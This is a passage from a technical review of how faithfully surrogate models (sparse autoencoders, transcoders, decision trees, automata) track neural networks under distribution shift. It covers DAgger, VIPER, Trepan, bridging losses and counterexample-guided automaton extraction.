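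The rotation can help in other settings. When Lim and colleagues used it alone with the GPT-2 sparse autoencoder, both measures improved on all three kinds of text. They kept 512 of the 768 directions there, so the rotation discarded much less.

Several details make the size of the improvement uncertain. Lim and colleagues chose the method's settings separately for each kind of text by monitoring the causal score and the change in loss on held-out samples, then reported the same two measures. They used a single random seed. The amount of data also had an erratic effect. On hallucination prompts, the GPT-2 transcoder's change in loss was 0.0014 with 2,048 activation vectors, 0.0121 with 4,096 and 0.0018 with 8,192. The method also raised the causal score on familiar text, from 1.011 to 1.109 for the GPT-2 transcoder and from 0.746 to 0.820 for Pythia's. Lim and colleagues attribute this to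 small differences between any sample and the full corpus, but it may also mean that part of the improvement is unrelated to distribution shift.

The reduction in loss was smaller in the larger networks. Loss fell by 41 to 97% for the GPT-2 transcoder but only 3 to 23% for Pythia's. In a further test on hallucination prompts with Llama-3.1-8B and a public sparse autoencoder, the change in loss fell from 0.0652 to 0.0602, and the causal score rose from 0.789 to 0.794.

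Training a new module from scratch on the unfamiliar text did not reliably help. Lim and colleagues did this with 100 million tokens (words or parts of words) of each kind of text, and in six of the twelve cases the change in loss was larger than with the original module. In the worst case, the GPT-2 transcoder on hallucination prompts, it rose from 0.047 to 0.276. Continuing to train the existing module on five million tokens never increased the loss, which suggests that the failures came from training from scratch and not from the new text.

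They also tested FaithfulSAE, a 2025 method that fits a dictionary to text the network itself has generated. This text should resemble the network's training data, so the method doesn't need an outside corpus that may differ from that data. But it may not resemble the text the dictionary is later used on. Compared with the original modules, FaithfulSAE reduced the change in loss in six of the twelve cases and increased it in the other six.

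A realigned dictionary may also need new labels. Each feature remains active on the same passages, but its direction in D has changed, and its effect on the output depends on that direction. On one prompt whose next word was "American", three features together favoured other words over nationalities before the adjustment (a score of −0.55) and favoured nationalities afterwards (+1.39). In a broader test on three groups of features, between 4 and 7% of the effects changed sign, so the old descriptions of what those features do would be wrong in those cases.

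### Extra features on misspelled text

Some researchers use sparse autoencoders to detect unfamiliar text. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained a small version of GPT-2 on simple stories without typing errors, and used the same stories to fit sparse autoencoders to its layers. They then added typing errors to new stories. When every word contained an error, nearly 30% more features were active at the sixth layer than on clean text, and the reconstruction error was often larger.

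Suresh and colleagues interpret the extra features as spurious concepts that the network infers from the misspelled words. But the sparse autoencoder, which was trained on text without errors, may have lacked a feature for what the network computes in response to them and approximated it by combining many unrelated ones. The extra concepts would then belong to the surrogate and not to the network. Counting features can't distinguish these explanations. Running the network with the reconstruction in place of its own activations would help, because a close match in predictions would at least show that the extra features preserve what later layers use.

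Either way, a reader can use the count to detect text that is unlike the fitting corpus. Suresh and colleagues combine it with the reconstruction error in a single score that gives more weight to features rarely active on familiar text. The score requires only the activations, so it is available before the network produces an answer. But it doesn't measure agreement, and a high score doesn't show whether the replacement model's prediction is wrong.

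Probes provide more indirect evidence. A probe is a small classifier that detects some property of a text, such as harmful intent, from a network's activations. Lim and colleagues cite a 2025 report by safety researchers at Google DeepMind, in which methods based on sparse-autoencoder features did worse on shifted data than methods that used the activations directly. This suggests that the features lost useful information or led the probes to rely on patterns that didn't carry over. However, a probe's accuracy doesn't measure how well a replacement model matches the network. A module could discard information that a probe needs but the network never uses, and its replacement model would still make the same predictions as the network.

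### Matching a layer's derivatives

Researchers can also look for signs of future disagreement without any unfamiliar text, by comparing how a layer and its transcoder respond to small changes in their input. Let f be a layer, g its transcoder, and J_f and J_g their Jacobians, the matrices of derivatives of each output with respect to each input. For a small change δ,

$$f(x+\delta) - g(x+\delta) \approx \big[f(x) - g(x)\big] + \big[J_f(x) - J_g(x)\big]\,\delta$$

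If a replacement model matches the source network's outputs at an input x but not its derivatives there, the two will diverge as the input moves away from x in at least some directions.

In a numerical version of the earlier two-feature example, f(x) = x₂, g(x) = x₁, and the two features are always equal in the fitting data. If both features rise by δ, the functions still match, but if only x₂ rises by δ, they differ by δ. The derivatives are (0, 1) for f and (1, 0) for g, so comparing them at a single familiar point is enough to reveal the mismatch.

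Shabalin and Piotrowski made this comparison for transcoders of Gemma 3 4B. They first identified "neuron features", transcoder features whose input and output directions both closely match those of a single neuron in the original layer. These features matched the layer's derivatives better than the others did, and they accounted for most of the transcoder's overall match. In late layers, keeping only the most active neurons, with no trained correction, matched the derivatives at least as well as the full transcoder. The transcoder's better reconstruction therefore did not come with a better match in derivatives, though the neurons' close match is not surprising, since they are part of the layer.

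In late layers, neuron features account for a share of transcoder feature activations that ranges from 58% in Gemma 3 1B to 83% in Gemma 3 27B. They are rare in the early layers of Gemma 3 4B. If the other features match derivatives as poorly in early layers as they do in later ones, replacement models may be most sensitive to small changes in early layers.

The other features also depend heavily on the random seed. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained transcoders of different sizes on one layer of Gemma 3 4B and looked for features that reappeared when they changed the seed. With about 32,000 features, 30% had a close match in the second run. With a million, only about 2% did, and these accounted for 14% of feature activations. This resembles the missing-information problem, in which many surrogates fit the data equally well. But it is weaker evidence than if the transcoders' predictions disagreed,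 because different sets of directions can add up to the same output. Running both transcoders on unfamiliar text would show whether their outputs diverge as well.

A mismatch in derivatives doesn't determine how large the later disagreement will be. The eight-leaf tree described earlier has a slope of zero inside every leaf, while its network has a slope of 1 or 0.5, yet the two never differ by more than 0.25 within the fitting range, because the tree jumps to a new value at each boundary. A mismatch is also harmless if it lies in a direction in which no real text moves the layer's input. But the risk is greater in a full replacement model, where errors in earlier layers change the input to later ones even on familiar text. Shabalin and Piotrowski didn't test whether transcoders with poorer derivative matches have larger fidelity gaps.

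## Errors that accumulate when a surrogate acts on its own outputs

In most of the shifts described so far, the new inputs came from outside, such as from another hospital or another kind of text, but a surrogate can also cause a shift through its own outputs. Suppose the first hospital has a second network that sets patients' insulin doses every hour, and an analyst fits a tree to its decisions. The network keeps everyone's glucose above 80, so the fitting data contain no lower readings. If the tree then replaces the network and gives one patient too large a dose, her glucose may fall to 60. The tree's leaf for the lowest readings repeats the dose that suited a reading of 85, although the network might have given none. Her glucose then falls further, so her next reading is even less like the fitting data.

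This shift arises only if the surrogate acts. If a doctor uses the tree to predict doses that the network still sets, she will see only readings that result from the network's doses, so ordinary held-out fidelity is a good guide to the tree's accuracy. Simply running a replacement model causes the shift, because each replaced layer works on the slightly wrong outputs of earlier ones.

### How disagreements add up over a sequence

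A policy chooses an action in each state, such as a dose for each set of readings. Let f be the source policy and g the surrogate. The fitting distribution P is the distribution of states f visits, and the shifted distribution Q is the distribution of states g visits. The analyst can't collect data from Q before fitting g, and every refit changes Q.

Suppose f and g choose different actions with probability e at each step along the source's path. Start both from the same state, with the same random events. They can first separate only at a state on the source's path, so the chance that g has left the path by step t is at most te. If each step off the path costs at most 1, the expected extra cost over T steps is at most

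$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} te = \frac{eT(T+1)}{2}$$

Ross and Bagnell derived a quadratic bound of this kind in 2010 for imitation learning, in which one policy learns to copy another's actions.

If e = 0.01 and disagreements are independent, g matches a whole 100-step path with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. If g never returns after leaving the path, it is off the path for an average of 37 of the 100 steps, despite 99% fidelity on the source's states. The quadratic growth is clearest when e is small. With e = 0.001, g is off the path for an average of 4.9 steps in a run of 100 and 18.8 in a run of 200, so doubling the length of the run nearly quadruples the number of steps off the path.

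Disagreements are rarely independent, and the effect of a 1% disagreement rate depends on how they are spread across runs. If every run contains exactly one disagreement, g never matches a whole path. If all the disagreements fall in one run out of a hundred, g matches the whole path in the other 99. An analyst who shuffles the states from many runs into a single held-out set can't tell these cases apart.

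The surrogate may also return to the path after leaving it. If it has an even chance of doing so at each step, it spends only about two steps in 100 off the path, and its total error grows in proportion to the length of the run. The quadratic bound therefore describes tasks in which one mistake can make every later step wrong.

### Collecting the states that the surrogate reaches

DAgger (short for dataset aggregation) is the standard remedy. The analyst first runs the source policy, records its states and actions, and fits a surrogate to them. She then runs the surrogate and records the action the source would take in each state the surrogate reaches. She adds these states and actions to the data, refits the surrogate on all the data, and repeats. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) describes this loop as a way to turn a control problem into ordinary supervised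 learning.

In the insulin example, the second round would include the reading of 60 and the network's dose for it. The refitted tree could then give the right dose at 60, even if it still made the original mistake at 85. The surrogate thus learns to recover from errors as well as to avoid them.

The labels are easy to get, since anyone with access to the source network can query it. Finding the states is harder because it requires letting an imperfect surrogate act. No one would let a tree choose doses for real patients to learn where it goes wrong, so the analyst needs a simulator, and the surrogate then learns from whatever states the simulator produces.

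DAgger's guarantee has the form

$$J(g) \le J(f) + uT\varepsilon + \tilde{O}(1)$$

where J is the expected total cost and ε is the lowest average training error that any surrogate in the family can achieve on the collected states. The last term stays roughly constant as T grows. The number u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the source takes over immediately afterwards. With T = 100 and ε = 0.01, the middle term is 2 if u is 2. If one wrong action can forfeit the whole run, u can be as large as 100, and the term is 100. The bound is then quadratic again, because u grows with T.

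### VIPER

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, adapted DAgger to decision trees. Their method, VIPER, gives more weight to states in which a wrong action would be expensive. It uses the source's Q-function, Q(s, a), which estimates the total future reward from taking action a in state s and following the source afterwards. The weight of a state is

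$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

where V(s) is the expected reward from following the source throughout. Consider cart-pole, a task in which a cart moves left or right to keep a pole upright. When the pole is vertical and still, either move is fine and the weight is close to zero. When the pole is about to fall, the wrong move ends the run and the weight is large.

In each round, VIPER samples states from the collected data in proportion to their weights and fits a new tree to them. After the last round, it returns the best tree from any round. If the source policy has no Q-function and only assigns probabilities to actions, VIPER uses the logarithms of those probabilities instead, so a state gets a large weight if the source gives any action a very low probability.

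Weighting the errors removes the factor u from the bound, so the extra cost is at most Tε plus the small term. A tree that chooses correctly in the critical states therefore has a bound that grows in proportion to T, even if it makes many harmless errors elsewhere. The proof doesn't strictly cover trees, because it requires a learning method with guarantees that tree-fitting algorithms lack. VIPER therefore uses the procedure as a heuristic.

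Bastani and colleagues tested VIPER on cart-pole, a simplified version of Pong, and Atari Pong with object positions as inputs instead of pixels. On all three, trees with fewer than 1,000 nodes matched the source network's perfect score. The trees were about a tenth the size of those DAgger produced.

A tree can get a perfect score without making the same moves as its network. Bastani and colleagues construct a task with two candidate surrogates. The first disagrees with the source on a share of steps that shrinks towards zero as the task gets longer, yet it earns no reward. The second disagrees on a substantial share of steps but earns almost as much reward as the source. VIPER's weights favour the second, which is the right choice for someone who plans to put the tree in control, but the first has higher fidelity for someone who wants to know what the network would do.

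Trees of this size are also hard to read. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a person can always look up the rules behind one of VIPER's actions, but can't work through a deep tree unaided. Limiting their size brings back the problem of limited capacity. According to *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021), policies extracted this way perform poorly when a tree can't approximate the source well, and collecting more states doesn't help.

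VIPER was designed mainly for verification, which means proving that a policy behaves correctly from every allowed starting state. For the simplified Pong game, Bastani and colleagues tried to prove that a ball starting in the top half of the screen always returns there within a fixed number of steps. Their program instead found a starting state from which the tree lost, although the tree had a perfect score in ordinary play. They fixed this by making the game's paddle slightly longer, without changing the tree. Like the rare groups of patients discussed earlier, the losing state was too uncommon for an ordinary test to reveal.

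### Errors passed from layer to layer

Depth in a replacement model plays a role similar to time in a policy. Suppose each transcoder is off by at most ε on the source network's own activations, and a change in its input changes its output by at most K times as much. Each layer adds its output to a running total, so if we leave attention aside, the error δ after each layer satisfies

$$\delta_{\ell+1} \le (1+K)\,\delta_\ell + \varepsilon$$

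After twelve layers, the error is at most 12ε if K is zero, about 21ε if K is 0.1, and about 257ε if K is 0.5. The actual error may be smaller because errors from different layers can partly cancel.

Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, tested this with twelve-layer versions of CLIP, a network that classifies an image by comparing it with the names of the possible classes. CLIP divides the image into patches and reads its final answer from a separate summary position. The team fitted cross-layer transcoders to the original network's activations, then ran them on activations that earlier transcoders had altered. In policy terms, this is fitting on the source's states without DAgger.

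The smaller-input version of the network, which divides each image into fewer, larger patches, was 61.65% accurate on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Replacing the last two layers at every position lowered accuracy to 61.20%, and replacing all twelve lowered it to 51.12%. In a separate analysis, Chatzoudis and colleagues measured fidelity directly by counting how often the predicted class changed.

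| Positions replaced | Layers replaced | Change in accuracy (points) | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches | Last two | −0.13 | 2.5% |
| Patches | Last five | +0.05 | 15.0% |
| Patches | All twelve | −11.1 | 35.2% |
| Summary position | Last one | −0.04 | 5.4% |
| Summary position | Last two | −0.07 | 7.2% |
| Summary position | Last five | +0.01 | 9.5% |
| Summary position | All twelve | +0.07 | 10.4% |

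Much of the disagreement does not show up in accuracy. Replacing the patches' last five layers changed more than one in seven predictions but left accuracy almost unchanged, because the changes corrected about as many errors as they introduced.

The test behind the 2.5% figure is weaker than it looks, because replacing the patches' MLP outputs in the last layer can't affect the answer. No later step carries information from the patches to the summary position. Replacing these outputs in the last two layers therefore tests only the second-to-last layer's transcoder, whose errors pass through just one more layer.

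Transcoders that differ moderately when measured one layer at a time can also differ greatly when they run together. For the version of CLIP with smaller patches, tested on 100 ImageNet classes, two rules for keeping features sparse gave average R² values of 0.951 and 0.908. When transcoders replaced every layer and position, accuracy fell by 1.2 points under the first rule and 13.6 under the second. The second rule left about twice as much variance unexplained but reduced accuracy eleven times as much.

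The test images came from the same datasets as the fitting images, so the replacement was probably the main cause of any shift in the activations. But the results don't separate that shift from the errors each transcoder would make even on the source's own activations. Adding up those errors without letting them affect later layers would give a useful comparison.

### Training replaced layers to work with original ones

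Fitting the modules while they run on one another's outputs, with a penalty on the final disagreement with the source, can reduce the overall error without making each module faithful. Suppose two layers of the source each add 1 to a number. Two replacement layers that add 3 and −1 produce the same total, 2, but if only the first layer is replaced, the total is 4. The second replacement compensates for the first, and neither does what its original does.

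Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, use a bridging loss to discourage this. They run the network up to some layer with one model and finish with the other. Let h and ĥ be the activations of the source and the replacement model after layer ℓ, let F and G be their remaining layers, and let y be the source's predicted probabilities. The bridging loss is

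$$\sum_\ell \mathrm{KL}\big(y,\,F_{>\ell}(\hat h_\ell)\big) + \sum_\ell \mathrm{KL}\big(y,\,G_{>\ell}(h_\ell)\big)$$

The first sum is large if the source's later layers can't use what the replaced layers produce. The second is large if the replaced layers work only on activations that other replaced layers have altered. A network with 28 layers has 2²⁸, or about 268 million, combinations of original and replaced layers. The bridging loss covers only those with a single switch between models, and each training step samples one place to switch to save computation.

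Hu and colleagues used a seven-billion-parameter source network trained to reason at length before answering. They replaced each of its MLP layers with the corresponding layer from an earlier model, plus a transcoder that supplies the difference. Much of the computation therefore remains as hard to interpret as before. With all 28 layers replaced, the surrogate's top prediction differed from the source's on 9.2 to 13.6% of tokens, depending on how many features were active. It differed on 28.5% without the transcoders, and on 8.5% when the team retrained the MLP layers without requiring them to be interpretable.

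Replacing only some layers always caused less divergence than replacing all of them. When Hu and colleagues removed the bridging loss, the activations still matched closely, but the predictions diverged much more under partial replacement. The increase was greatest when they replaced the final layers. This suggests that without the bridging loss, the later replacement layers had adapted to the errors of the earlier ones.

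### Generated text and images

A language model also acts on its own outputs when it writes text, because each token becomes part of the next input. Hu and colleagues measured the 9.2% disagreement on text that the source had written. If both models always chose their top prediction and disagreements were independent, the chance that their texts still matched would fall to about one half after seven tokens. Many of these differences would be harmless changes of wording, so matching the source's exact text is too strict a test for a long answer.

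Text that degenerates into repetition is a better sign of trouble. Hu and colleagues found it in 0.2% of the source network's answers and 3.3 to 12.1% of the replacement models' answers, averaged over four benchmarks. One replacement model degenerated on 2.4% of problems from MATH-500, where answers averaged about 4,000 tokens, and on 17.7% of problems from a harder mathematics contest, where they averaged about 13,000. If the risk per token were constant, the longer answers would raise the rate to only about 8%. The risk may rise as errors accumulate, but Hu and colleagues suspect that harder questions also make degeneration more likely.

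The image generator FLUX.1[schnell] starts from random noise and refines it in four steps, each of which takes the previous step's result as input. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) replaced 32 MLP layers in 16 of its 57 blocks with transcoders. Over 512 prompts, the final internal representations of the original and replacement models' images had an average cosine similarity of 0.784 (1 means the same direction) and a mean squared difference of 0.479. In the examples shown, the replacement model kept the overall composition, the placement of objects and the style, but lost textures, small objects and sharp edges. The similarity score is hard to judge without a comparison, such as the similarity between two images that the original model makes from the same prompt with different noise.

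Another test by Mazur and colleagues shows how much the refinement steps can magnify a small error. In each run, they used a local replacement model for one of the four steps and the original model for the other three. The local replacement model includes error terms, so it differs from the original only by rounding.

| Step replaced | Mean squared difference in the final result |
|---|---|
| First | 0.025 |
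| Second | 0.0031 |
| Third | 0.00054 |
| Fourth | 0.000079 |

Replacing the first step produced a squared difference about 300 times as large as replacing the last. The rounding errors may not have been equally large at each step, but the steady pattern suggests that later steps amplify them. The source network ran those later steps, so the amplification comes from it rather than the surrogate. Even a very accurate surrogate could therefore produce a noticeably different image if its small errors come early.

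### Changed environments

DAgger and VIPER collect the states that a surrogate reaches in the training environment. Suppose the analyst used a simulator of the first hospital's insulin, and the second hospital uses a faster-acting kind. The network and the tree still agree at the same readings as before, but their doses now lower glucose further. Readings that were rare in the simulator may become common, and some patients may reach readings that the simulator never produced. The density-ratio bound can limit the error from the rare readings that become common, but at new readings the tree again repeats the dose from its outermost leaf.

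*MAVIPER* (2022) extends VIPER to tasks with several agents, where the states each agent encounters depend partly on what the others do. A tree fitted against one set of opponents may encounter unfamiliar states as soon as those opponents change strategy.

Verification doesn't remove this limit, because a proof depends on a description of the environment. The proof for simplified Pong assumes no friction, perfectly elastic bounces and a vertical ball speed within stated limits. Under those assumptions, it covers every allowed starting state, including ones that never occurred in play, but it doesn't cover a faster ball. It also applies only to the tree, so it doesn't show whether the source network would win.

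The bridging loss has a similar limit. Hu and colleagues trained on transcripts of reasoning about mathematics, code and science, so their loss covers the activations that replaced layers produce on that kind of text. On a legal contract, both the text and the errors passed between layers could differ from those in training. An analyst who has such contracts could continue training on them, just as an analyst with a simulator of the second hospital could run DAgger again.

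## Query synthesis and active sampling

When the data used to fit a surrogate are too narrow, an analyst can usually broaden them by constructing new inputs, because the source network can label any input. Fitting a surrogate on constructed inputs is called query synthesis, and it also tests the cause of a fidelity gap. Labels on the right new inputs should narrow the gap if it came from missing information, but if the surrogate is too simple, they should help little and may only move its errors elsewhere.

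Engineers who study slow computer simulations routinely choose which inputs to run. Vaughan, Sudjianto and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Neural Networks based on Additive Index Models*, contrast them with people who explain machine-learning models, who often have only observational data. Craven and Shavlik's Trepan and a later tree-growing algorithm by Bastani, Kim and Bastani avoid this restriction by using active sampling, in which the surrogate built so far determines where the next inputs come from.

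### How Trepan grows a tree

Trepan first replaces the labels in the training data with the network's own answers. The tree starts as a single leaf, and Trepan repeatedly chooses a leaf to split. It always takes the leaf N with the highest value of

$$\mathrm{reach}(N) \times \big(1 - \mathrm{fidelity}(N)\big)$$

where reach is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at the leaf, and fidelity is the share of those inputs on which the leaf's label matches the network's. The product is the leaf's contribution to the total disagreement.

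The order in which Trepan grows the tree also depends on the fitting population. Suppose 40% of the first hospital's patients reach one leaf, where fidelity is 90%, and 1% reach another, where it is 50%. The first leaf scores 0.04 (0.4 × 0.1) and the second 0.005 (0.01 × 0.5), so Trepan splits the first. If the analyst has limited the size of the tree, it may never split the second. At a hospital where 30% of patients reach the second leaf, that leaf would score 0.15.

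Few training examples reach the leaves deep in a tree, so an ordinary tree-learning algorithm chooses its last splits on little evidence. Trepan generates new inputs until each leaf has a minimum number. Craven and Shavlik set this minimum at 1,000 in their 1996 experiments, and Craven's doctoral thesis, *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (1996), raised it to 10,000. If 20 training examples reach a leaf, Trepan generates another 980 or 9,980, depending on the minimum.

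Each constructed input must satisfy the conditions on the path from the root to the leaf. Trepan uses the training data to estimate each feature's distribution separately. For a feature with a few possible values, it uses their frequencies. For a continuous feature, it centres a narrow bell curve on every observed value and averages the curves. It then restricts each distribution to the values the path allows and draws every feature independently. If the path's only condition is "age > 50", Trepan draws ages from the over-50 part of the age distribution and blood pressures from the distribution for all ages.

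Trepan's splits can combine several features in an m-of-n test, which an input passes if it meets at least m of n listed conditions. For example, "at least two of: over 50, smoker, high cholesterol" is a 2-of-3 test, and a tree that tests one feature at a time would need five splits to express it. Trepan starts with the best single condition. It then tries adding others, keeping m the same or raising it by one each time, for as long as the test gets better at separating the network's labels.

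Constructing inputs that pass such a test takes an extra step. Suppose the path requires at least one of "smoker", which applies to 20% of patients, and "high cholesterol", which applies to 30%. Trepan imposes "smoker" with 40% probability and "high cholesterol" otherwise, then draws the other feature from its own distribution. Both conditions hold for 24% of the patients constructed this way. If an analyst instead drew both features from the same separate distributions and discarded patients with neither condition, both would hold for 14% of those remaining. Trepan's sample therefore over-represents patients who meet more conditions than the test requires.

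Trepan stops splitting a leaf when it is confident that nearly all inputs there get the same label. If every label so far agrees, the number of inputs it needs is

$$\frac{z^2(1-\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon}$$

where ε is the tolerated share of exceptions and z is the normal cutoff for the chosen confidence. With ε at 5% and confidence at 95%, the settings in the 1996 experiments, this comes to 52 inputs. The guarantee applies to inputs drawn from Trepan's estimated distributions, and a group that is rare under those distributions can still get a different label from the network.

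### Removing the constructed inputs

The 1996 paper reports fidelity between 85.7% and 95.9% on four datasets, but it compares Trepan with ordinary trees on accuracy and size, not fidelity. Craven's thesis compares the standard version of Trepan with modified versions, which is relevant to the cause of the gap. One modified version used the network's labels on the training data but constructed no further inputs. Another constructed them by sampling uniformly from the whole input space. The table gives the standard version's fidelity on held-out data and the effect of each change.

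| Task | Fidelity of standard Trepan | No constructed inputs | Uniform sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 96.0% | Clearly lower | Considerably lower |
| Word stress in English | 91.0% | Clearly lower | Considerably lower |
| DNA promoters | 89.1% | Clearly lower | No considerable loss |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | About the same | No considerable loss |
| Congressional votes | 96.8% | About the same | No considerable loss |
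| Telephone faults | 89.3% | Considerably higher | Much lower |

The heart-disease and promoter datasets are small, with 303 and 468 examples. Without constructed inputs, fidelity on these tasks often fell as the tree grew, which suggests that the later splits fitted chance patterns in the sample. The protein-coding dataset has 20,000 examples, so constructed inputs had less to add. This is roughly what one would expect if the trees lacked information. However, Craven measured fidelity on held-out data from the original population, so the results show that queries can make up for a shortage of data under P, but not that they narrow the gap under Q.

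The telephone task, where the source was an ensemble of 20 networks, is the exception. Many of its features depend on one another, and Trepan ignores most of these dependencies because it draws each feature separately. As a result, the tree used some of its splits on combinations of values that rarely occur, which lowered fidelity under P. Those splits might have raised fidelity in a population where the dependencies had changed, but Craven didn't test such a population.

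Trepan re-estimates the feature distributions at a node from the training examples that reach it, in order to preserve some dependencies between features. For example, high blood pressure might be more common at a node for patients over 50. Trepan uses the new distributions only when they differ significantly from the old ones. Leaving out the re-estimation made almost no difference on any of the six tasks.

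Craven also tested the role of capacity by restricting Trepan to splits on one feature. With the same number of splits, the restricted trees had lower fidelity on most tasks. On the promoter task, a single m-of-n test matched the networks better than much larger trees of single-feature tests. Part of Trepan's fidelity therefore comes from the greater capacity of m-of-n splits, but these are harder to read. The standard promoter trees averaged about nine conditions per split.

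Extra labels helped little when Craven applied Trepan to a network that forecasts the exchange rate between the dollar and the German mark. Trepan's decision tree had to predict whether the network would forecast a rise or a fall. The tree reached about 80% fidelity with its first split, and further splits barely improved it, although Trepan considered at least 1,000 inputs for each split. Craven attributes this to the network's forecasts clustering around zero, which gives the boundary between rises and falls too many twists for a small tree to represent.

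### An elevator network under new traffic

In one experiment, Craven did measure fidelity under a shift that had not influenced the sampling. The source network controlled elevators in a simulated ten-storey building, deciding whether each car stopped at a floor or continued. Craven ran it for 30 simulated hours in which all passengers were travelling down, and recorded 16,623 states with the network's decisions. He fitted a Trepan tree to these records, then recorded new states from the network under three kinds of traffic.

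| Traffic in the test | Fidelity |
|---|---|
| Down only, as in fitting | 89.4% |
| Down and up | 90.8% |
| Down and twice as much up | 91.9% |

Fidelity rose slightly under the shift. The tree has only four splits, so it probably captures a broad rule that the network follows in all three kinds of traffic. In the down-only test, most disagreements occurred in states where the network's scores for stopping and continuing were almost equal. If upward traffic produces fewer of these close decisions, that alone would raise fidelity.

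The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the constructed inputs helped. Craven didn't test a tree fitted without them under the new traffic, and a tree this small might have transferred just as well without them. The score is also hard to interpret without knowing how often the network chose each action, because a surrogate that always predicted "continue" could score highly if the network rarely stopped. Finally, the network remained in control throughout, so the experiment doesn't test the accumulating errors that DAgger and VIPER address.

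### Sampling from a Gaussian mixture

In 2006, Bucilă, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil also used synthetic data to shrink a large ensemble. They labelled synthetic inputs with the ensemble and trained a small neural network on them, a technique they called model compression. Their goal was speed rather than interpretability. According to Bastani and colleagues, researchers who fitted trees to synthetic data in this way generated it by rejection sampling, drawing inputs from the whole distribution and discarding those that didn't reach a given node. If one input in 1,000 reaches a node, collecting 1,000 inputs there takes about a million draws.

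Bastani and colleagues avoid this waste by sampling directly from each node's region. They first fit a Gaussian mixture to the training data, which represents the population as several overlapping groups, each with its own mean and spread for every feature. They assume that the features are independent within each group, but differences between the groups can still represent some of the correlations in the population.

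A node of a tree corresponds to a box, with a lower limit sᵢ and an upper limit tᵢ for each feature, either of which may be infinite. To sample from the box, the algorithm gives group j a new weight proportional to

$$w_j \prod_i P_j(s_i \le x_i \le t_i)$$

Here wⱼ is the group's original share of the population, and Pⱼ is the probability that feature i falls within the box's limits under the group's normal distribution for that feature. The algorithm picks a group using these weights and draws each feature from that group's normal distribution, cut off at the box's limits.

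Suppose 80% of patients belong to a group with a mean age of 40 and 20% to a group with a mean age of 70, both with a standard deviation of ten years. At a node for patients over 60, the older group's weight rises from 20% to about 90%, so the algorithm draws most of those patients' other features, such as their medication, from the older group. Trepan uses a separate distribution for each feature, so it would draw those other features from the whole population unless it re-estimated their distributions at that node.

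At each node, the algorithm chooses the split that best separates the network's labels, scored by Gini impurity, a standard measure of how mixed the labels are. Bastani and colleagues define the "exact greedy tree", g*, as the tree this procedure would produce with infinitely many inputs at every node. They prove that the tree ĝ fitted with n inputs per node converges to it. For any positive ε and δ, there is an n large enough that

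$$\Pr\Big[\Pr_{x \sim M}\big[\hat g(x) = g^*(x)\big] \ge 1 - \varepsilon\Big] \ge 1 - \delta$$

where M is the fitted mixture. The proof assumes that M is cut off at some finite distance and that no two splits tie for best.

The guarantee depends on M because the algorithm chooses the splits of g* by their scores under M, and the theorem measures agreement between ĝ and g* under M. If M misrepresents the first hospital's patients, more queries bring the tree closer to the wrong target. Even if M represents them perfectly, the tree may be a poor guide at the second hospital. The theorem also compares ĝ only with g*, which may itself disagree with the network because it has a fixed number of leaves and the algorithm chooses its splits one at a time. *Interpretability via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017), a shorter account of the method, describes the guarantee as avoiding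 overfitting, which is accurate because overfitting comes from having too few inputs.

Bastani and colleagues compared the method with CART, a standard tree-fitting algorithm that constructs no inputs, on 12 combinations of task and source model, and the new method had higher fidelity on all 12. Five of the sources were neural networks trained for classification or regression. For classification, fidelity is an F₁ score, and the last column uses 1 minus that score as the mismatch. For regression, the figures are mean squared differences from the network's outputs, so lower is better.

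| Task | CART | Active sampling | Share of mismatch removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer (F₁) | 0.949 | 0.956 | 14% |
| Skin disease (F₁) | 0.964 | 0.997 | 92% |
| Prostate cancer (F₁) | 0.820 | 0.842 | 12% |
| Car fuel economy (squared difference) | 2.59 | 2.37 | 8% |
| Student grades (squared difference) | 5.10 | 4.27 | 16% |

Active sampling removed nearly all of the mismatch on the skin-disease task and 8% to 16% of it on the other four tasks. The remaining mismatch on those four may be due to limited capacity or to a mixture that fits the data badly. As in Craven's comparison, the test data came from the original population.

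Bastani and colleagues also measured how consistently the method produces the same tree. They extracted ten trees from the diabetes forest and counted how often nodes in the same position had exactly the same split. With 2,000 inputs per node, 52% of splits matched, compared with 22% for a method that uses rejection sampling. With 20,000 inputs, the figures were 67% and 25%. Direct sampling therefore resolves much of the ambiguity under M, but even with the larger sample, a third of the splits varied between runs. Some of these differences may be harmless, since two trees can test different features, or slightly different thresholds, and still give almost the same labels.

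### Searching for counterexamples

The method in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) centres on searching directly for inputs on which the surrogate and the network disagree. Trepan and the mixture method choose where to sample without this search. A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time, updating a list of numbers called its state. In the paper's experiments, it then accepts or rejects the whole sequence. The surrogate is a finite automaton, a diagram with a limited number of states and an arrow from each state for every symbol. A reader can follow the arrows to see whether the automaton accepts a given sequence.

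The method builds on L*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* learns an automaton from two kinds of query. A membership query tests whether the network accepts a particular word, which only requires running the network. An equivalence query tests whether a proposed automaton matches the network on every word and, if it doesn't, returns a counterexample.

Suppose a network accepts words made of the letters a and b when they contain an even number of a's. L* might first construct a one-state automaton that accepts every word. The word "a" is a counterexample. L* then constructs a two-state automaton that matches the network on every word, with one state for an even number of a's so far and one for an odd number.

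An equivalence query probably cannot be answered exactly for a real network, because there are infinitely many words to check. Testing random words is one substitute, but it may take a long time to find a difference between two models that nearly match. Weiss and colleagues instead build a second, rougher automaton by dividing the network's possible states into regions and treating each region as a single state. They explore the two automata in parallel and, whenever the two conflict, run the network on the words involved. If the proposed automaton was wrong, L* receives a counterexample. If the rough automaton was wrong, the method splits one of its regions in two and restarts the search.

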